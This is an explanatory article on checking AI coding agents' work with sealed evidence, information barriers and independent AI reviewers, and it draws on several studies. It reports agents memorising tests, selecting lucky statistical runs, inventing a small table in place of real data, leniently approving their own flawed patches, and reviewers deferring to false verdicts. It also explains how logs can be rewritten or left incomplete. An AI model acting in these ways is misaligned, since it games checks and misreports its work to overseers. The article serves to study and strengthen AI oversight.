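# Information barriers and independence when AI systems review evidence

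## What is a review of sealed evidence behind an information barrier?

A review of sealed evidence behind an information barrier is a way to check an AI system's work. One AI system, the builder, makes something, such as a program or a data analysis, and makes a claim about it. Another AI system, the reviewer, receives a fixed set of material and tries to show that the claim is false. The reviewer does not see the builder's reasoning or self-assessment.

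The procedure responds to a problem with coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run commands and keep going until a task looks finished. Such an agent often writes the program, writes the tests, decides what the tests should expect, and then reports that everything passes. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that the test results then come from the same agent whose work they are supposed to verify. Agents also write more code than people can read line by line, so Sion and April argue that human control has to move from the code to the evidence about the code.

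### A claim about payments

Suppose a coding agent has written the payment part of an online shop and claims that retrying a payment never charges a customer twice. (The example adapts one of Sion and April's.) A customer presses "pay", the server charges the card, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The customer's app can't determine whether the payment went through, so it sends the request again. To prevent a second charge, the app includes the same identifier, called an "idempotency key", in the original request and every retry. A server that has already handled that key should return the earlier result without charging the card again.

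The builder hands over the specification, which includes the rule that a key belongs to a user, along with the code and a log of passing tests. These make up the evidence packet, the only material the reviewer may use. The packet excludes the builder's account, meaning its reasoning, explanations, summaries and self-assessment, so a note like "I went through all the retry cases carefully" is left out.

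"Never charges a customer twice" is still too vague to refute because it doesn't define a retry. A more precise version would be that, for any user, any number of payment requests carrying the same key leave at most one transaction in the database. A single sequence of requests that leaves two transactions would refute this claim. Sion and April put falsifiable claims like this, along with the evidence each one requires, into what they call a Verification Contract. A human approves the contract before any code exists, so the builder cannot weaken the claim afterwards to fit what it built.

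### From claim to verdict

Before the review starts, someone seals the packet, which means fixing its contents so that any later change can be detected. The reviewer then begins in a fresh context, which is a new model session that contains nothing from the builder's session.

The reviewer reads the specification and looks for a way to get two transactions out of one key. The builder's log covers a retry right after a timeout, with the customer still logged in. But the specification ties the key to the user and doesn't mention the login session, so the reviewer sends a payment, lets it time out, logs out, logs back in as the same user and retries with the same key. This produces two transactions, because the code had stored each key with the session and no longer recognised the old key after the new login.

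That is a refutation, meaning a reproducible observation or valid argument that shows that the claim is false. The fault is plausible. Sion and April planted a similar one in a test service, and the builder's own tests missed it in every run.

A remark that the retry logic "looks fragile" would not have been a refutation. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which concerns machine-checked proofs for software fixes, applies the same rule strictly. Agents with access to everything draft the specifications, and agents with access to almost nothing attack them. An attack counts only if it succeeds when someone runs the proof checker, the repository or the task's tests, so an attacker's opinion that a specification is weak is not enough.

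Many checks neither pass nor produce a refutation. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), separate roles propose a check, run it, and review whether it was sufficient and ran properly. There are four possible outcomes: the obligation holds, the evidence refutes it, the check is unavailable in this environment, or the check failed to complete. By design, a refutation requires conclusive evidence, while an obligation can hold on limited evidence. Evidence from the record can neither establish nor refute an obligation about the world. In the shop example, the builder's log records past tests, so no number of passing lines establishes what the running service will do with a retry. A reviewer who has the log but cannot run the code should report the check as unavailable rather than report that the obligation holds.

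Even a competent review will leave part of the payment claim unresolved. If the shop runs on several servers, two retries could reach different ones at the same instant, but a reviewer whose test environment has only one server can't test this. Sion and April's sample report handles this by marking the retry requirement "violated", attaching the offending sequence of requests, and separately listing concurrent retries across servers as not verified.

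The specification may also omit a detail, such as whether an empty key is valid. A reviewer that rejected the code on that point would be enforcing a rule it made up. Bernstein's *Fresh-context review gate*, part of a tool that coordinates coding agents, therefore has a "questions" verdict as well as "pass" and "fail". Only "pass" lets the change go through automatically, and a response the software cannot parse counts as a "fail".

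A reviewer's error is a miss if it passes a false claim or overlooks a fault, and a false alarm if it rejects a true claim or reports a fault that does not exist. The reviewer here would have made a miss if it had stopped after repeating the builder's own retry test.

After a refutation, the builder receives the sequence of requests, the result, and the guarantee that the result violated. The builder repairs the code, or rejects the counterexample if it contradicts the specification. The reviewer then runs its full set of tests again on the new version. Sion and April limit this loop to a fixed number of rounds (three in their study) and report whatever is still broken at the end.

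### The two directions of the barrier

An information barrier is a rule about what information may pass between builder and reviewer, enforced by technical or organisational means. It has to work in both directions, for different reasons in each.

The barrier keeps the builder's account from reaching the reviewer. Sion and April describe the danger using S for the specification and Ŝ for the builder's reading of it. The builder derives both the program P and its tests T from Ŝ. If Ŝ differs from S, P can pass every test in T even though neither matches S, and the passing tests then seem to confirm the misunderstanding. In the shop, Ŝ might be that a retry always happens within one login session. A reviewer who began by reading "keys are stored per session, so retries are safe" could easily adopt Ŝ and test nothing beyond it.

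Withholding the account blocks only one of the routes by which Ŝ can reach the reviewer. The code also embodies Ŝ, so Sion and April have their reviewer write its first tests before it sees any code. The test log is a product of Ŝ too. It belongs in the packet as something to examine, but under their rules the builder's tests never count as evidence on their own.

From reviewer to builder, the barrier stops the reviewer's tests. Here the worry is that a test the builder can see becomes a target. The programs that pass a given set of tests far outnumber the programs that satisfy the specification, and an agent working towards a pass has no reason to prefer the latter. Sion and April measure the damage as an evaluation gap:

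evaluation gap = P(program passes the visible tests) − P(program passes the hidden tests)

where both sets of tests come from the same specification. A builder who could read the reviewer's payment test might make the code recognise that test's particular key, and the gap would open without any improvement to retries in general. Sion and April cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in which coding agents did memorise test inputs. In their own main study the gap was zero, since the builder's programs passed the hidden tests every time. So hiding the tests is a precaution against something that some builders do under some conditions. It costs little, since the builder still gets the counterexamples it needs for repairs. Each counterexample does give away one case, and a builder could patch only that case, but the rest of the tests stay hidden.

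Barriers can also separate reviewers from one another. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that probe computer systems for security holes, specifies what each judge may see. Two reviewers score the same packet in isolation, and neither knows which model produced the work. A separate checker gets one frozen claim from a review and only the excerpts cited for it, then decides whether the excerpts support the claim. The checker never sees a score.

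### Four kinds of independence

Calling the reviewer "independent" can mean at least four things, and a given review may have some of them and lack others.

- Independence of context: the reviewer has no access to the session in which the builder did the work.
- Independence of model: the reviewer is a different model from the builder, typically from a different developer.
- Independence of management: neither the builder nor the software loop that runs it starts, configures or stops the reviewer.
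- Independence of incentive: the reviewer's objective does not depend on the builder's success. A reviewer that earns its reward when the change ships has the builder's incentive.

A different human reviewer brings both a different memory and a different mind, so nobody needs to separate context from model. Two sessions of the same language model have the same weights but don't share a conversation, so a reviewer can be independent in context without being independent in model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, writes context independence as a difference between two probabilities. The reviewer's findings follow P(findings | artifact), while those of a reviewer inside the builder's session would follow P(findings | artifact, G), where G is the transcript of the work. Song classifies independence a little differently, adding a "temporal" kind (the reviewer has no memory of earlier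 review rounds) and a "structural" kind (the reviewer is not subordinate to the builder), which comes close to independence of management.

None of the four properties guarantees that the builder's and reviewer's errors are independent. Let B be the event that the builder misreads a requirement and R the event that the reviewer misreads it the same way. Their errors are independent if P(B and R) = P(B) × P(R). Suppose each misreads 5% of requirements. If their errors are independent, both misread 0.25% of requirements, or one in 400. If the same badly worded sentences mislead them both, the figure can be as high as 5%, or one in 20, in which case the reviewer catches none of the builder's misreadings.

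A reviewer could come from another company, start from an empty context, answer to another manager, gain nothing from a pass, and still misread the same sentence about retries as the builder. Song notes that using a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. The problem is older than language models. Sion and April cite Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. One has to measure how strongly the builder's and reviewer's errors correlate.

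### Where the idea comes from

The separation of roles comes from independent verification and validation in software engineering. Verification checks whether a product meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. NASA set up a programme for this in 1993, following recommendations by the National Research Council and the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. The engineering association IEEE (2004) defined three kinds of independence in its standard 1012, which Sion and April's scheme adapts. Technical independence requires people who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem, which the standard calls a "fresh viewpoint". Managerial independence lets the verifiers choose what to examine and how, and report without the developers' approval. Financial independence puts their budget under outside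 control, so that nobody can block an inconvenient investigation by withholding funds. The current edition of the standard is IEEE (2024).

But the classical form of this arrangement separates people, managers and money. It does not restrict the flow of information, and verifiers and developers still work closely together. Information barriers have a precedent in finance, where one firm may both advise on a takeover and trade the shares involved. Dolgopolov's *The Origins of Modern Regulation of Information Flows in Securities Markets* dates the creation of "Chinese Walls" inside securities firms to the 1960s and early 1970s, and connects it to brokers who used inside information to win commission business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Insider Scandals Reveal Cracks in ‘Chinese Wall’*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission made clear in a 1968 settlement with Merrill Lynch that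 it expected such walls between departments, but it did not dictate their design. The walls did not always work, and the same article recounts a guilty plea over a tip passed to the arbitrage department at Kidder Peabody.

Law firms also use information barriers. The American Bar Association's model rules, as the D.C. Bar quotes them, define a "screened" lawyer as one whom the firm isolates from a matter through the "timely imposition of procedures". Timeliness matters in AI review too, since a barrier set up after the reviewer has read the builder's explanation is of little use. Banks and law firms use barriers mainly to protect confidential information from misuse. In AI review, the builder's account need not be secret, but the barrier keeps it from the reviewer because it might affect the reviewer's judgement.

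### Fresh-context review in current tools

Programmers can already use a simple form of this review. Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding agent, Claude Code, include a review step before anyone treats a task as done. A subagent, meaning a helper session with its own context, checks the diff (the list of changed lines) against criteria the user supplies. It doesn't see "the reasoning that produced the change". For longer unattended work, Anthropic describes having a fresh model try to refute the result, so that the agent doing the work doesn't grade it.

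In the shop, that would keep the builder's account of sessions and keys away from the reviewer, which gives the review independence of context but not of management. The reviewer runs as a subagent of the session that wrote the code, and that session receives the findings directly, makes the fixes and can start another review. Bernstein's gate is stricter on this point because the review is a pipeline stage that runs after the builder finishes, always in a new session, and the user can require a different model. The software also raises an error if text from the builder's transcript appears verbatim in the reviewer's prompt.

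## What does sealing evidence prove?

The seal on an evidence packet matters when a review goes badly for the builder. Suppose the reviewer in the shop has just produced two transactions from one key. Without a seal, the builder could swap in corrected code, or a specification that ties keys to login sessions, and claim the reviewer had tested the wrong version. A seal lets anyone check which version the reviewer had. It helps much less in establishing whether the evidence was good to begin with.

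### How a seal works

Sealing relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

1. Someone freezes the files, which means copying the specification, code, logs and test results to a place where the builder cannot write.
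2. A program computes the hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and hashes the manifest. This last hash stands for the whole packet.
3. The program records that hash and the time somewhere the builder cannot alter, such as another organisation's timestamping service.
4. At review, the reviewer's software hashes the files it received and compares the result with the record. If any file has changed, the hashes differ.

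A published hash also commits the publisher to one version of the contents without revealing them. So a reviewer can publish the hash of its hidden tests before it sees the code, and prove later that it didn't tailor the tests to the code. If the contents are easy to guess, such as the single word "pass", the publisher has to add a long random string before hashing. Otherwise a reader could hash the likely answers and see which one matches.

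Logs grow while the builder works, so sealing them takes an additional technique, such as a hash chain. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agents' runs, traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

Hash chains are good at detecting tampering. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that verification caught all 500 attempts to tamper with a chained log of ten entries. The attempts covered editing an entry, deleting one, swapping two, forging a hash, and forging an entry while patching the link that follows it. But the chain used a secret key that the attacker didn't have. A builder that held the key could rewrite the log from the first entry and produce a chain that verifies.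 For this reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator. Storing the latest hash with an outside party would expose such a rewrite, because the new chain would no longer match the stored hash.

### ATOBench's judging protocol

*ATOBench*, the security benchmark whose judges work in isolation from one another, applies these ideas to a whole evaluation. Its agents attacked a deliberately insecure web shop and wrote 450 reports on what they found. The researchers froze the scoring rubrics and the definition of each finding that a report could claim. For every call to a judge, the software stored hashes of the packet and the judge's instructions, along with the model requested, the software version and the output. Anyone who doubts a score can check which evidence and instructions produced it.

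The software also froze each judge's review before anything else read it, so no judge could revise a review after learning of an objection. If two reviews disagreed, or a checker found that the cited excerpts didn't support a review, a separate adjudicator decided from the packet.

Two judges read each of the 450 reports and decided whether it claimed the finding in question and whether the logs supported the claim. They agreed on 416. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.90 for both questions. An adjudicator settled the other 34, and a human security expert then audited all 450. The expert couldn't see which model had written each report either.

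The hashes make the judging traceable, but they don't show whether the judges were right. Every judging role ran on the same model, GLM-5.2, which was also one of the five models under test. Blinding hid from the judges which reports came from GLM-5.2, but two sessions of the same model could still make the same mistake. Their high agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the human audit is the better reason to trust the scores.

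### Four properties of evidence

It is easy to run together four properties that evidence can have:

- It is unaltered since a certain time.
- It existed by that time.
- It is true.
- It is complete.

A seal proves only that the evidence has not changed since it was sealed and that it existed by the recorded time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* calls this an "existence and integrity proof". A packet timestamped Tuesday may be a month old, or the builder may have picked it from twenty packets that day.

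ATOBench's experiment shows how evidence can be unaltered and still false. In half of the runs, a program between the agent and the web shop changed selected responses before the agent saw them. In one attack, the agent typed database commands into the login form (an "SQL injection"). The attack worked, but the agent saw the message "Invalid email or password". A log of that message would pass every hash check and still be wrong about the shop. Agents reached a properly supported finding of SQL injection in 33 of 75 normal runs and in none of the 75 runs with changed responses, although the median run with changed responses took 14 more actions. A reviewer who had only the sealed logs of those runs could easily have concluded that the login was safe.

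Nor does a seal make the contents harmless to the reviewer, since sealed text can still sway its judgement.

### The record and the world

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* sets a rule that a builder's record cannot settle a claim about the world. This guards against assuming that a log is true because it was faithfully kept. Evidence about the world has to come from inspecting or running the delivered work. If only the builder's record supports the final result, the system returns "unverified", even when every check has passed.

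A model still has to apply the distinction, and it can fail to. In one case, the task was to rank documents by similarity to a query and deliver the fifth. The builder got the ranking wrong, but the verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, certified the result with a score of 0.9998 because the delivered document matched the ranking in the builder's own log. When the researchers substituted the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, it claimed only that the log contained this ranking and the file contained this document, and the verdict dropped to "partial". On another task, both models made the mistake, certifying a repaired database by comparing it with the builder's own repaired copy.

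Gaps in a record can cause false alarms too. In a correct run of the document task, a fault in the stored log had replaced the output that showed a software version. Luna treated the missing line as proof that the builder had used the wrong version.

The same limit applies to *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), a system that fixes in advance which combinations of checks justify which conclusions. For example, a security report needs a description and a published advisory before analysts investigate it. The system hashes these rules before allowing any checks, to keep anyone from softening a requirement after a failed check. A program outside the agent's control writes each result to a ledger and blocks any conclusion that the results don't justify. On 480 tasks made from public records, an agent that could see the rules and its own results still reported false conclusions in 26.7% of cases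 without the block, and in none with it.

That zero follows from the set-up, because the rules in this benchmark were also the answer key and the checks were exact. Khosravi and Huo are open about this. Authorisation, they write, "compares recorded evidence with the program, not with the world". Provided that the software records and displays results faithfully, they prove that

P(user sees a false conclusion) ≤ P(the rules are wrong) + P(a recorded result is wrong)

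and both terms on the right can be large. On 240 other tasks, a language model judged passages of text instead of reading exact fields. False conclusions then appeared in 4.6% of tasks with the block and 4.2% without it, so the block gave no protection against wrong observations. Requiring a second judgement that agreed with the first brought the figure down to 0.8%, at a cost of 1.2 extra model calls per task.

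Wrong rules also led to unsupported conclusions, and setting rules in advance preserves their mistakes. In one test, a model wrote the rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical trials and left out certain deadline extensions. Of the 70 unsupported conclusions in that test, 55 involved a trial that had filed for such an extension.

### Missing evidence

Omissions are harder to catch than false entries because every item in the packet can be true. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway, which other staff run, lists four.

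Zhao proves that signing a log cannot show that it is complete. The proof compares two possible histories with identical logs. In one, the agent sent three approved emails. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. Anyone who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, so a verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hashes don't change this, because they protect only entries that the agent wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another sealed log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

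Refuting a claim is easier than passing it, because a "pass" verdict depends on the evidence being complete. In Zhao's model, one authenticated email is enough to refute a claim if a complete log of approvals contains no approval for that email, no matter how many other emails are missing. For the reviewer in the shop, a single sequence of requests likewise refuted the claim, whatever else the packet lacked.

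Whole runs can go missing as well as single entries. Suppose the shop also wants a new fraud filter, and the builder claims that its filter beats the old one. The bar is a statistical test that a worthless filter clears in 5% of runs by luck. The builder runs the test 20 times on different samples of customers and seals the best run. If the runs are independent, the chance that a worthless filter clears the bar at least once is

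1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. With five runs it would be 23%, and with 59 runs 95%.

The sealed run is also much weaker evidence if the builder picked it from many runs. Suppose a good filter passes in 80% of runs and a worthless one passes in 5%. If the builder made only one run, a pass is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely from a good filter as from a worthless one. If the builder picked the best of 20, a good filter is almost certain to pass and a worthless one has a 64% chance, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. The sealed packets could be byte-for-byte identical in the two cases, and both seals would be valid.

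AI systems do select in this way. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A statistically significant result should come up by luck at most 5% of the time, but the agents reported one in between 54% and 98% of cases. Reaching those rates with independent tries would take about 15 and 76 attempts, respectively. The agents were searching within a single session, so selection can happen even if no one discards a run.

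The builder's assurance doesn't help much. In one reanalysis of published data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this did not fix the problem because the data had already influenced which tests they counted.

Selection can also be part of a system's design. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined two systems that automate research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, over 200 trials each. Both systems score several candidate experiments and keep the one with the highest score. The scoring step has access to results on the test data, which are meant to give an unbiased final measurement, and the study found that these results influenced which experiment was kept.

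### Can a sceptical reviewer force full disclosure?

In separate papers in 1981, Grossman and Milgrom made the classic economic argument that a reader need not worry about omissions. The argument assumes that the sender can stay silent but cannot lie, which is roughly the situation of a builder with authentic, sealed evidence.

Suppose each builder has a whole-number test score from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely, and wants the reviewer's estimate of its score to be as high as possible. If every builder stayed silent, the reviewer would assume the average, 5, so builders with 6 or more would do better to show their scores. The silent builders would then have scores from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5, so those with 3, 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average among the silent would fall to 1, then to 0.5, until only builders with a 0 had nothing to gain by showing their scores.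 Economists call this process "unraveling", and it lets a reviewer who assumes the worst about silence learn every builder's score.

*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives two standard reasons why this can fail. Disclosure may be costly, and the reader may not know what the sender can disclose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible despite the cost exactly when every sender would be at least as well off after paying it as one who revealed the worst information for free. In the example, a builder with a score of 1 would not prove it if doing so cost the equivalent of 2 points.

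Limiting the reviewer to a pass or fail verdict can also let builders withhold their scores. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that senders can have room to withhold when readers can choose only among a few actions. If the reviewer passes any builder whose expected score is at least 5, everyone can stay silent and pass. A builder with a 9 gains nothing by disclosing its score, and a builder with a 2 would fail if it did. The reviewer can prevent this by announcing beforehand that a missing score counts as a failure.

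The most serious failure arises when the reviewer does not know what evidence exists. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unraveling breaks down across a range of models when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has none. Take the same scores, but let half of all builders have no score because nobody ran the test. Of 22 typical builders, 11 have no score and average 5 in quality, while the other 11 have one score each from 0 to 10. Suppose those with 0 to 4 keep quiet. The silent group then has 16 members, and its average is

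(11 × 5 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 16 = 65/16 ≈ 4.1

The process stops there because a builder with a 4 does better by staying silent, while a builder with a 5 does better by disclosing it. A builder with a 0 also stays silent, and the reviewer, unable to distinguish it from builders with nothing to show, treats it as a 4.

When a reviewer receives one sealed run, an honest builder that made only that run cannot prove that it didn't make 19 others. A reviewer that assumes 20 runs will reject honest builders, but one that assumes a single run will accept builders that ran many times and submitted a lucky result. Scepticism works better for evidence that the reviewer knows should exist. If the shop's contract requires a test of simultaneous retries and the packet has none, the reviewer can count the omission against the claim.

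### Registering runs in advance

Registration lets the reviewer know what evidence should exist. Before starting, the builder lists every run it plans, with the data and pass mark for each, in a register it cannot edit. The reviewer can then see which runs have no result. The reviewer can also set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of runs. With 20 runs, a threshold of 5%/20 = 0.25% per run reduces the chance that a worthless filter passes at least one to 1 − 0.9975^20, or about 4.9%.

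The weakness of registration is that a builder could first make 20 private runs and then register only the best one, and the timestamp would look normal. Registration therefore needs another safeguard, such as test data that another party releases only after the list is fixed. Gunsilius and colleagues note that specifying the whole analysis in advance would avoid the selection problem, but it would also remove the flexibility that makes coding agents useful to analysts.

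### Logging by a third party

A log that the builder doesn't write can reveal what the builder's own log leaves out. The harness, the software that runs an agent, has to call a language model to do anything, so *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate process to record every request and reply in a chained ledger outside the harness. A public service timestamps the latest row. Automatic comparisons then look for omissions, which are in the ledger but missing from the harness's record, and for inventions or rewrites, which are in the record but missing from the ledger.

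Zhao reports that the outside log exposed all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a hash chain over the harness's own log exposed none. The automatic comparison was essential, because people or models who only read the ledger answered questions about the run no better than before.

But a third-party log covers only what passes through it. If a builder makes 19 runs on another machine with another account, none of them appear in this ledger. Most of what readers cited from the ledger was the agent's own words. The ledger proves that the agent wrote them, but they can still be false.

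### Re-execution

Rerunning a builder's work produces evidence that does not depend on the builder's log. Agent-as-a-Verifier replays the builder's recorded commands in the original software environment and inspects the resulting files. On 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, it picked a successful attempt 30 times, compared with 24 for a method that used the same model but only read the transcripts. The two methods differ in other ways, so re-execution may not account for the whole gain. Re-execution also took tens of minutes per attempt, while reading took seconds.

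An exact replay doesn't protect against selection, because a reviewer that reruns the builder's lucky test with the same data and random seed gets the same lucky result. The reviewer needs new data. A worthless filter that passed in the best of 20 runs has only a 5% chance of passing on a new sample, so a worthless filter's overall chance of passing both stages is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%. The new run is equally strong evidence however many runs the builder discarded. The drawback is that a good filter with an 80% chance of passing each run has a 20% chance of failing the new one.

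Sometimes no new data exist, as with a historical survey. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent instead, from the beginning, on many subsets of the original data. Let p be the p-value the agent reported, meaning the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no effect. Their multiplier λ is the chance that the agent picks the same analysis when its p-value comes out that low, divided by the chance that it picks the analysis at all. If there is no effect, Bayes' rule gives

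P(p-value this low | the agent picked this analysis) = λ × p

An agent that ignores the results has λ = 1 and needs no correction. If λ = 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. The correction requires many runs of the agent and assumes that the agent's selection habits are stable and that no human adjusted the prompt after seeing the data.

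### Random checks after sealing

Re-running everything may be impractical, but a reviewer can test a random sample of a sealed packet. If 5% of the results in a long log are false, 20 random checks have about a 64% chance of finding at least one false result, and 59 checks have about a 95% chance. But 59 checks would miss a single false result among 1,000 about 94% of the time, so sampling is suited to detecting widespread falsification, not one crucial lie.

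The reviewer has to choose the sample after the builder has sealed the packet, or the builder could make sure that the sampled results are sound. The builder must also be unable to influence the choice. If the packet's own hash determined the sample, the builder could keep changing a meaningless character until the hash produced a sample of only sound results.

Random tests of a program can also miss faults that only unusual inputs trigger, as a task in Agent-as-a-Verifier shows. The builder had to write fast code for a calculation on matrices, or grids of numbers. The benchmark reset its random generator to the same seed each time, so its correctness tests used one fixed matrix per size, and the faulty code received full marks. Drawing new matrices after sealing would have improved the tests but probably not exposed the fault, because the builder had itself tried 500 ordinary random matrices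 of each size and seen no failure. The fault appeared only when numbers in the same matrix differed enormously in scale, and the verifier found it by running the code on 4,083 matrices that included such cases.

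## How does the builder's account affect the reviewer's judgement?

A sealed packet can still mislead the reviewer if it includes the builder's opinion of its own work. In the payment example, the builder wrote "keys are stored per session, so retries are safe." The first half describes the code correctly, but the second half is wrong.

The note could mislead a reviewer through anchoring, the tendency to start from a value or conclusion and move too little away from it as evidence comes in. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. The typical guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A reviewer that starts from "safe" may likewise need more evidence than it should to reach "unsafe".

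Another danger is deference, where the reviewer finds the fault, or at least signs of it, but trusts a confident author over its own findings.

The reviewer may also check the builder's argument instead of the work. It could confirm that the code stores keys per session, agree that the conclusion seems to follow, and accept the claim without testing anything else.

### Reviewing in the builder's own session

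When a model reviews its work in the session where it did the work, it sees both an explanation of the work and a conversation that presents the work as its own. A fresh reviewer may receive the builder's explanation, but the work isn't presented as its own, so the two cases need separate evidence.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied the first case by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as "3" for 1 + 1. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui measures the "self-correction blind spot" as

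blind spot = 1 − P(correct final answer | error in the model's reply) / P(correct final answer | error in the user's message)

Tsui tested how often models recover from errors in a user's message and from the same errors in their own replies, using about 2,000 problems, from simple sums to multi-step mathematics. A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when the errors are in its own reply. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

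These models were often able to correct the error but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, which rarely include examples of someone making a mistake and then fixing it. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

The 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how many faults a fresh session would catch in practice. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a small or negative blind spot. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

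In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ratings instead of corrections. Ten models, including GPT-5, rated the correctness or risk of code and other actions. The action appeared either as the model's own earlier turn or in a user's message in a fresh context. Models tended to be more lenient when it appeared as their own turn. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a patch that carried out a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

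The model was most lenient toward bad work, so its ratings also became less informative. The probability that a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one was 0.99 in the fresh context, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The accompanying plot compares GPT-5's ratings of its own code with another model's ratings of that code, so the change of rater may explain part of the drop.

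Explicitly telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Where the work appeared in the conversation mattered much more, especially if the model really had just produced it. The bias was weaker when the researchers had inserted the work into the conversation. Tsui inserted errors in the same way, so the small blind spot in Tsui's reasoning models doesn't show that such models judge their own work fairly. Khullar and colleagues did find the bias in reasoning models, and giving those models more room to reason didn't consistently help.

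A fresh context removes this source of leniency, even if the reviewer is the same model as the builder. However, the reviewer may not find many more faults. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found no significant difference between a fresh-session review and a single review in the original session.

### A fresh reviewer and someone else's verdict

A reviewer in a fresh context can still defer to a verdict in its instructions. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of the same work with and without one short note. The reviewers were four models that could inspect the finished work with tools, for example by running code or querying a database. Each model judged about 980 tasks three times without the note and three times with it, and the majority verdict from each set of three counted.

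The note attributed a confident verdict to a domain expert. This verdict was always the opposite of the one the reviewing model had reached without the note, so it was correct only when the model had been wrong. Automatic checks determined which verdicts were correct.

| Reviewer | Correct verdicts reversed by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
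| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

False notes reversed about a quarter of all correct verdicts. Choosing the most capable reviewer would not have solved the problem, because Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the four reviewers without a note, was also the most easily swayed by one.

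More thorough checking would not help either, at least for the two Claude models, because they often reach the right conclusion and then override it. In one task, the builder had to copy 200 customer records into a database. With the false note, the reviewer counted the 200 new rows, confirmed that the data were right, and failed the work anyway, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of models sorted the harmful reversals by cause and put 67% of Sonnet 4.6's and 75% of Opus 4.7's in this category.

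Sometimes the note did lead the reviewer to check less. Another task called for an analysis of a database with 300,024 employees, but the builder invented a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the reviewer counted the records in the real tables and scored the work 25% complete. With a note that everything was done, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30, confirmed that the builder's tables were well formed, never queried the real ones, and scored the work 95%.

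### Who speaks, and how confidently

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note. Sonnet 4.6 received failed runs and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and marked the kinds it found in each run. The note said that the run contained every kind on the list. The effect is the number of kinds the note caused Sonnet to add, divided by the number Sonnet left unmarked without the note. If Sonnet marked two of seven kinds without the note and six with it, the effect would be (6 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 80%.

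The effect was 80% when the note cited a domain expert, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier AI reviewer. It also varied with the note's confidence, from 62% for "definitely" to 22% for "possibly". There was no answer key for the kinds of error, so these figures measure how far the reviewer moved, not how often it was wrong. Outside the review of agents' work, changing the named source can have even larger effects. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with an identical text fell from 95% to 15% when the stated source changed.

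An AI builder's account may therefore influence the reviewer less than an expert's would. Its position in the packet may weaken it further, because a note in the middle of the builder's record had roughly half the effect of the same note in the reviewer's instructions. Both versions of Brown and colleagues' main test included the full record of the builder's run and any comments by the builder, so the test measures only the effect of adding a third party's verdict. The effect of removing the builder's account could be larger or smaller.

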